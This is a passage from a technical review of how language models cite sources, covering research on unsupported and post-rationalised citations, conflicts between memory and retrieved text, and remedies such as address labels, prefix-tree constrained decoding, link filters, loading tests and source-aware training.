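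Software that checks support did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that if a model looks for a page that agrees with what it has already written, the page will support the claim. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't be the full explanation here, because the researchers had edited the supporting number out of the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passages contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages.

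The checker was a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It must have been overlooking wrong numbers, because a plain text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Chaganti scored support mainly with the same type of checker, which may have missed some wrong numbers too.

### What makes a model add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computations of Llama 3.1 8B to see how it decides to cite. They gave it short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each one twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After writing the answer, the model had to choose between an opening square bracket, which begins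 a citation, and a full stop.

The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given token. They measured how far each copy shifted the model's choice:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

$d$ is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. The subscripts stand for the run with the copied activations, the run with the irrelevant document and the run with the relevant one. If $d$ is 3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one, a copy that raises the −5 to −1 scores 4/8 = 0.5, which means it restores half of the difference.

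The question was identical in both runs, but the activations at the word "Uganda" in it reflected whether the document had mentioned Uganda. Copying these activations from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential, although one might expect them to be if the model cited a page because it had taken the answer from it. From this, van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides to cite largely by matching names between the question and the document, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

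They could also change the citations while barely affecting the answers. When they multiplied the output of the relevant components by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out.

However, the experiment made name matching look effective because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A model could do the task perfectly by checking whether the document mentioned Uganda. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name the capital. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the idea of two parallel processes is still a hypothesis, though it fits the behaviour of Command R+, which often cited a passage on the right topic once the passage contained the right words.

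### Reading and recalling in the same sentence

A model can draw on both a retrieved document and its weights to write a single phrase. Lewis and colleagues examined a clue about Hemingway in which a retrieved passage strongly influenced the beginning of *The Sun Also Rises*, but the generator could finish the title without it. Similarly, a different passage dominated at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*, but its influence faded after the first token. BART without retrieval also completed this title when the researchers gave it the clue up to the opening "A". The passages apparently helped select each book, and the weights were enough to complete its title.

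Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to measure both contributions at the moment a model writes a citation. They used the two main parts of each layer in a language model. Attention brings in information from other tokens, including those in the retrieved documents, so the researchers treat it as the reading pathway. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time and stores many of the facts that the model has learned, so they treat it as the recalling pathway. Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers for the token:

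$$\mathbf{x}^{(l)}=\mathbf{x}^{(l-1)}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)}$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the list after layer $l$, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{attn}}$ is the addition from attention and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ffn}}$ the addition from the feed-forward network. They computed four scores for each citation number:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | How similar the token's final state is to the states of the document tokens it attends to |
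| Attention sink usage | The share of attention that goes to the very first token of the input, which some researchers think helps the model combine information |
| Parametric force | The length of $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ffn}}$, or how strongly recall changes the running list |
| Pathway alignment | Whether $\mathbf{v}_{\text{attn}}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ffn}}$ point the same way (1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1) |

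For example, if attention adds (3, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (0, 4), parametric force is 4 and pathway alignment is 0. If the network adds (−4, 0) instead, the force is still 4 but the alignment is −1, because what the model recalls now points in the opposite direction from what it read.

Two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. The 3-billion-parameter model produced 208 correct and 93 incorrect citations, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 465 correct and 107 incorrect ones.

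Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations had higher parametric force than incorrect ones in both models. Earlier researchers had blamed errors in RAG mainly on models relying too much on memory, which would predict the opposite. Dassen and colleagues argue that recall can confirm what the model has read, and that errors arise when the two pathways are poorly coordinated. In the smaller model, correct citations also had higher pathway alignment. In the larger model, the direction of the difference depended on which statistical classifier they used, so their claim that bigger models coordinate the pathways differently is tentative.

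The labels record whether a cited page supports the answer, not whether the answer came from that page, so high parametric force doesn't show that memory makes citations more honest. A model that answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees would also show strong recall and a correct citation. Well-known facts might produce the same pattern for a simpler reason, since they are probably both easier to remember and easier to find on a page. The results count against treating memory as the only cause of bad citations, but they can't distinguish a citation that memory helped to verify from one that the model attached to a remembered answer.

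The method is also far from reliable as a detector. For the larger model, 19% of all citations were incorrect, compared with 33% of those flagged by the best version of the method, so about two out of three warnings were false alarms.

### When memory and documents disagree

*ClashEval (2024)* measured what models do when their own answer differs from the text in front of them. When the model's answer was right and the text was wrong, they responded as follows:

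| Model | Kept its correct answer | Followed the wrong text | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

Llama 3 kept its correct answer least often, in 20.8% of cases. All six models did much better when the text was right and their own answer was wrong, keeping the wrong answer in only 4 to 7% of cases.

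These models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer results from Abbas and colleagues also suggest that models weigh the retrieved text against what they learned in training. Their models followed the text less often when the planted year was less plausible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also kept the original value more often for claims it could produce without passages (13.2%) than for claims it could not (2.9%).

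A model can also report the disagreement. The 14-billion Qwen model did so in about a quarter of its cases. When the edited passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, it gave that date, cited the passages and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. For a reader it is probably the best response, because it keeps the citation honest and makes the doubt visible. (Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate of answers from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.)

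### Does origin matter if the page supports the claim?

One could object that readers have no reason to care whether the answer came from the linked page. If a reader opens the page and finds the claim there, it is equally good evidence whether the model read it before writing the claim or found it afterwards. People also write sentences from memory and then look up references for them.

This is mostly right for a reader who opens the page. Lack of support is also the bigger problem on current evidence. Between 23 and 61% of the commercial models' citations failed Onweller and colleagues' fact check, while 1 to 16% of the claims in the editing test came from memory. The studies cover different models and tasks, but a developer who could fix only one problem should probably start with support.

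Even so, the way a model finds a page affects how strong the page is as evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a typical page on the subject supports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the model picks one page at random and the page supports the claim, the claim is 90% likely to be true. Now suppose the model already has its answer and looks through ten pages for one that agrees. It will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but it will also find one 65% of the time if the claim is false ($1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$). Finding one therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only to $1/(1+0.65)\approx61\%$. (This assumes the pages' errors are independent. If pages are copied from one another, ten pages give the model fewer chances to find agreement.) The reader sees the same supporting page in both cases and can't know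 about the other nine.

Many readers also never open the page. In the introduction to their own paper, Dassen and colleagues deliberately cited Shakespeare's *Sonnets* for the claim that citations increase trust. At the end, they admitted the citation was false and asked whether the reader had noticed.

Whether an answer came from the cited page matters most when the facts change. Suppose a health agency lowers the maximum daily dose of a medicine from four tablets to three and updates its page. Before the update, a model could answer "four" from memory and cite the page, and checking the answer against the page would not reveal the problem. After the update, the model may still answer "four" and link to the page that now gives three. This should be fairly rare, since models in *ClashEval* kept a wrong answer against a correct text in only about one case in twenty. A reader would catch the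 mistake by opening the link, but one who trusted the citation would follow the old limit.

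## What stops or catches links written from memory?

Software can block links written from memory by restricting the model to a list of allowed addresses while it writes. It can also check the finished answer by comparing each link with the search results or testing whether the page loads. Some researchers have instead trained models to name the documents they learned from, so that even a citation from memory leads to a real document.

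### Short labels in place of addresses

A model that sees no web addresses in its search results has none to miscopy. Suppose a search on Roman silver returns three pages. Before the model reads the results, software replaces each address with a short label and stores the pairs:

| Label | Address |
|---|---|
| L1 | `museum.example/coins/4417` |
| L2 | `museum.example/coins/4471` |
| L3 | `library.example/roman-silver` |

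The model reads each page's text under its label and writes "The hoard held 340 silver coins [L1]." Software then looks up L1 and inserts the museum's address. If the model writes a label that matches no page, such as [L7], the software can drop the label or ask the model to try again. WebGPT's numbered links worked in much the same way. The guarantee is the same as for any system that prints links from its own records.

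Short labels also make copying errors rarer. If a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, about 0.4% of 40-token addresses contain an error, compared with 0.02% of two-token labels. But the remaining errors are harder to notice. A wrong digit in an address usually breaks the link, whereas writing L2 instead of L1 gives a working link to the wrong page. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving most possible labels unused. If software picks 30 three-letter codes at random from the 17,576 possible, a random error produces another valid code only about once in 600 times.

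The software has to keep the stored pairs for the whole task. If a second search starts again at L1, an old label in the model's notes will point to a new page, so the software should continue with L4. Multiple agents in the same system need to share one list. An ordinary software lookup would have avoided the leftover codes in MS-Agent's reports.

Retrieved pages also contain links. Software has to label or remove these too, or the model will receive full addresses and may copy them. Any address the model writes elsewhere in its answer still needs a separate check.

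### Blocking tokens with a prefix tree

If the model does write the address itself, software can use constrained decoding, as GopherCite did for its quotations. A prefix tree tells the software which tokens to allow. It stores a list of addresses as branching paths, and addresses with the same beginning share a path until they differ. This is the tree for the three addresses above, with tokens chosen for illustration:

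```
start
├── museum.example
│   └── /coins/
│       └── 44
│           ├── 17 ── end
│           └── 71 ── end
└── library.example
    └── /roman-silver ── end
```

As the model writes, the software follows the path from the start and blocks every token that does not continue it:

| Written so far | Allowed next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `museum.example`, `library.example` | Any other domain |
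| `museum.example` | `/coins/` | `/research/`, `/roman-silver` |
| `museum.example/coins/` | `44` | `45`, or ending the address here |
| `museum.example/coins/44` | `17`, `71` | `18` |
| `museum.example/coins/4417` | The end of the address | Anything else |

In the second row, the tree blocks `/roman-silver` because that path exists only on the library's site. This rules out the blended addresses that Rao and colleagues suspect research agents write, but the model can still confuse 4417 with 4471 because both are on the list.

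De Cao, Izacard and colleagues used this method in GENRE, a system that finds Wikipedia articles by writing their titles (*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, 2020). Their tree held about six million titles and took up about 600 megabytes. They trained BART, the same model that Lewis and colleagues used for RAG, to read a text with one name marked and write the title of the article about that person, place or thing. Averaged over six test sets, the F1 score was 79.6 without constraints, 85.1 when the tree allowed any Wikipedia title, and 88.8 when it held only a short list of candidates for each name. The constraint therefore also made the model more accurate, probably because some of its invalid titles were close to the correct ones.

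De Cao and colleagues also applied the tree to links inside running text. The model copies out a sentence and marks names as it goes. The software switches to the tree when the model opens a link and switches back when the title is complete. A chatbot could use the same method to constrain only the addresses it writes and leave the rest of its text unconstrained. The software would have to recognise every way an address can begin, because a model that typed one as plain text would not trigger the switch by opening a link.

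*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with constrained decoding on web addresses. Models wrote code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar, where a request works only if the service has defined its address. The researchers either retrieved the service's documentation for the model or turned that documentation into rules that blocked invalid tokens. Retrieval reduced invented elements, such as addresses and parameters, but did not eliminate them, while the rules cut invalid addresses to zero.

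On 395 tasks where the model had to write the whole request, retrieval raised the share of correct requests by 113% on average, the rules by 209%, and both together by 332%. These are relative gains, so a 100% rise means twice as many correct requests. Several models, however, did worse with both than with neither. On a second set of tasks, taken from real code, retrieval hardly changed that share. The rules guarantee only that an address exists, and it can still be the wrong one for the task.

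### When nothing on the list fits

A prefix tree always leaves the model at least one way to continue. If the user asks about Viking swords and the list contains only the three pages on Roman silver, a model that has started a link has to finish one of those three addresses. Developers can add a fourth path that means "no suitable source", but this helps only if the model selects it.

*GRAFT* (2026), by da Silva, Yan and colleagues, describes a system that recommends related papers from a collection of 11,359 papers on language processing. A prefix tree ensures that the model names only papers in the collection, but some of the papers it names have little to do with the query paper. Software therefore checks a graph that links each paper to those with the most similar problems, methods, results or contributions, and drops any candidate that the graph does not connect to the query paper. This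 check raised the share of related papers among the top 20 results by 13% in relative terms. The gain is partly built in, because the test used the same graph to determine which papers counted as related.

The constraint can also make the model pick a worse page than it would have from the full list. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) attributes this to software applying the constraint one token at a time while the model's probabilities still include pages that are not on the list.

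For example, suppose a user asks about Roman silver bowls, and the model's unconstrained probabilities for complete addresses are these:

| Address | On the list | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `museum.example/research/silver-bowls` | No | 0.65 |
| `library.example/roman-silver` | Yes | 0.30 |
| `museum.example/coins/4417` | Yes | 0.04 |
| `museum.example/coins/4471` | Yes | 0.01 |

Of the three listed pages, the library's is by far the most probable, with 0.30 of their combined 0.35, or 86%. But the model writes the domain first, and it gives the museum's domain a probability of 0.65 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.70, where the 0.65 comes from a page that isn't on the list. Both domains are on the list, so the software blocks neither. If the model picks the museum's, only the coin pages remain, and the answer cites page 4417 for a claim about bowls.

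Wu and colleagues measure this mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. In the example, the ideal probabilities for the first token are 0.14 for the museum and 0.86 for the library, the model's are 0.70 and 0.30, and the divergence is 0.67. They prove that for a corpus drawn at random from all possible documents, the divergence is at least roughly

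$$\frac{0.05\,A}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible documents that the corpus contains. $A$ measures how far the relevance within each branch of the tree is concentrated on a few documents, and it is 1 if a single document accounts for all of it. The mismatch is therefore worst when the corpus is small and only a few documents matter. The bound holds for large vocabularies and breaks down when $A$ is close to 1.

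Beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings at each step instead of one, can help. In the example, it would keep both domains and compare the complete addresses. The result then depends on whether the software scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens each time it blocks others. If it does, as GopherCite's did, page 4417 scores 0.70 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.56, higher than the library's 0.30. If it doesn't, page 4417 scores only 0.04, and the library's page ranks higher. De Cao and colleagues tried both methods and found that leaving the probabilities alone worked better, perhaps for this reason.

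Beam search ranks each beginning by the total probability of all the documents that share it, so in a large corpus, a beginning shared by many mediocre pages can outrank one that leads to a single excellent page. Wu and colleagues simulated the first step of a search through 8.8 million passages divided into 256 branches. For each query, they used an existing ranking model to pick the 50 most relevant passages, then checked how many of the branches containing them were among the 50 highest-ranked. On three sets of queries, between 54 and 68% were. The top-ranked branch contained one of the 50 passages in 70 to 90% of cases. The researchers tested only one way of coding the passages and call the results an approximate reflection of their theory.

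These problems matter most for systems that pick from millions of documents without running a search first. After an ordinary web search, the list may hold only a few dozen addresses. Software can compute the probability of every complete address and choose the most probable one, which avoids both the premature choice of a domain and the crowded branches. The model has also already read the listed pages, so it is less likely to favour a page that isn't on the list.

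### Comparing links with the retrieved set

After the model finishes its answer, software can extract every address and delete any that are not in the retrieved set. Unlike constrained decoding, this filter doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities, so a developer can add it to any model.

Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a filter of this kind in the review site's customer support chatbot. The chatbot draws on about 370 help articles. For each question, software compares the user's words with the articles' titles, summaries and headings, and puts the full text of up to five articles into the model's input. In Yelp's tests, this selection found about 94% of the relevant articles. In the prompt, Yelp instructs the model to answer only from the articles it receives.

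Yelp's engineers were surprised to find that the models frequently invented hyperlinks, even though the corpus was small and known and the models received whole articles and an explicit instruction. The engineers wrote software that collects the valid links from the retrieved articles and checks that every link in the finished answer is among them. Yelp does not report how many links failed the check. The new chatbot resolved twice as many queries as the old one, but the old one could only match fixed phrases, so this doesn't show how much the link check contributed.

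Yelp allows only links that appear in the articles, whether or not the software has opened the linked pages. This is a sensible rule for a company's own help pages, since a Yelp employee presumably put each link there for a reason. The rule would be weaker on the open web, where any retrieved page can link to a dead or misleading one.

The software also needs a rule for when two addresses count as the same. It should ignore harmless differences such as tracking tags, or it will delete links that a search returned. But if it compares only the domains, it will let through any invented address on a site that appeared in the results.

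A filter and a loading test, which requests each page to see whether it opens, catch different links:

| Link in the answer | Filter by retrieved set | Loading test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, page works | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Retrieved, page dead | Keeps it | Removes it |
| From memory, page works | Removes it | Keeps it |
| From memory, page never existed | Removes it | Removes it |

The third row is the common case. In the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, 89% of the links written from memory worked, and a filter would have deleted all of these working links. Software could instead fetch the linked page, add it to the retrieved set, and give its text to the model, which could then decide whether to cite it.

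### Testing links with urlhealth

Rao and colleagues built a loading test called urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call as a tool. It requests an address and labels it "live" if the page responds normally. If the site returns a 404 error, the tool applies the archive test and labels the link "dead" or "likely hallucinated". It labels everything else "unknown", including blocked requests and failed connections.

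They gave the tool to three models and asked them 435 questions from ExpertQA. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search and check links while writing. Google's interface did not allow both at once, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer first and checked its links in a separate step. The models could replace bad links and check again.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Unknown | Average rounds |
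|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

The rates with the tool describe the final answers, while the "unknown" column covers every link the models proposed, including those they later dropped.

Replacing bad links cannot explain most of these large reductions. With the tool, only 2.4% of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed were dead or likely hallucinated, compared with 16.0% without it. The rates with the tool were 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. Rao and colleagues observe that Claude spent its rounds mostly checking its long lists of links rather than replacing invented ones. The models may have picked safer links because they had to check them. The two conditions may also have counted different kinds of links, since the larger ExpertQA test used the search tools' lists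 of sources.

Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the links with unknown status in a browser and found that 11% were dead. At the rates they found for each model, counting the dead links among the unknowns would raise the broken-link rate by about 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 1.7 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. The true rates with the tool are therefore probably between 1.5 and 3%, still a clear improvement.

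A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less. It called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. In its final output, 7.5% of links did not work, and 48 of the remaining links were likely hallucinated. The tool had identified these links correctly, but the model had to decide whether to remove them. A few more lines of code could have deleted every flagged link automatically.

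### A page that loads may be the wrong source

To save time, urlhealth usually checks whether a page is available without downloading it. A "live" result therefore doesn't show what the page contains. If the model wrote the address from memory, the system may have confirmed that the page exists without anyone having read it.

Retrying links until one works can favour wrong pages. Suppose a model guesses a newspaper's eight-digit article number and tries again whenever the link fails. If each guess has a one in 200 chance of reaching some article, 14 guesses have about a 7% chance of reaching at least one, and that link will pass the test even if the article is about something else. A link to a home page passes even more easily, and Grok 2 often gave home pages without any such incentive.

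Readers who click a broken link can tell that something is wrong. If the model replaces it with a working link to an irrelevant page, the problem is harder to notice and the claim is no better supported. Rao and colleagues propose that future systems restrict links to pages the model has visited, which would prevent fabricated links. Testing whether links load would still be useful for finding pages that have disappeared since the search engine indexed them.

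### Training a model to name its sources

All of these methods block or catch links written from memory. One could instead try to train the model to remember which document each fact came from, so that it can cite sources correctly from memory.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers created 100,000 short documents about fictional people, each with an identifier. For example, the document stating that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams has the identifier `bro-goo-aus-joh`, made from the surnames of the people in it. They first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions with citations on half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

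The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only at the end of each document, the model learned to produce it after the whole document but not after a single fact, so its citations were poor. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers. A prefix tree restricted the model to identifiers of real documents, so the other 52.7% of correct answers cited real documents, but the wrong ones.

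Khalifa and colleagues also tried random eight-digit identifiers, which are as arbitrary as a newspaper's article numbers. The model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, so a model can learn arbitrary numbers if they are repeated often enough in training. Here, each identifier appeared after every sentence of its document, in several shuffled copies, over ten passes through the data. The prefix tree also helped. With 100,000 identifiers among 100 million possible numbers, the first five digits usually narrow the choice to one or a few documents, and the tree rules out nearly all other endings.

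Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also tried placing the identifier only at the end and having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This improved citations with less harm to the model's general ability, but each answer took longer to write. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite.

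In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real documents (Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers) as well as invented ones that the models could not have seen before. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and identified each document by its title because the models memorised titles better than numbers. Software again limited citations to known titles.

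Adding only the title to the end of each document did not work well, because the models could cite passages they had memorised word for word but not facts stated in other words. The researchers therefore had another model write extra training text that restates the facts in many forms. Some of it consists of questions about what a named document contains, and some consists of answers with the documents that support them. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone. Citations kept improving as the researchers added more of this text, up to 16 times the length of the original documents, so getting reliable citations for a whole training corpus would be very expensive.

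Huang and colleagues also compared citations from memory with citations from retrieval. Retrieval did better than memory when the search returned good results and worse when it returned poor ones, and combining the two did best overall. Citations from memory might therefore be a useful fallback when a search fails. But they cannot cover anything published after the model's training, and a cited page may have changed or disappeared since then.

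It is less clear whether such citations show where an answer came from. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, each fact appeared in only one document, so a correct citation named the document the model had learned it from. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, and the Qwen models had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts before the experiment. A model could also produce an answer and then predict a plausible title for it, which would make the citation post-rationalised even though nothing was retrieved.

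### Which faults each remedy removes

In this table, "yes" for labels and prefix trees applies only to links that the software controls. If the model writes an address elsewhere in the answer, the filter is needed. The table also assumes that every address on the software's list was real at some point.

| Remedy | Fabricated | Dead | Not retrieved | Unsupported | Post-rationalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
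| Labels for retrieved addresses | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Prefix tree of retrieved addresses | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Prefix tree of a whole corpus | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Filter by retrieved set | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loading test | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Filter and loading test together | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Training to cite, with a list of known titles | Yes, because of the list | No | No | Partly | Unclear |
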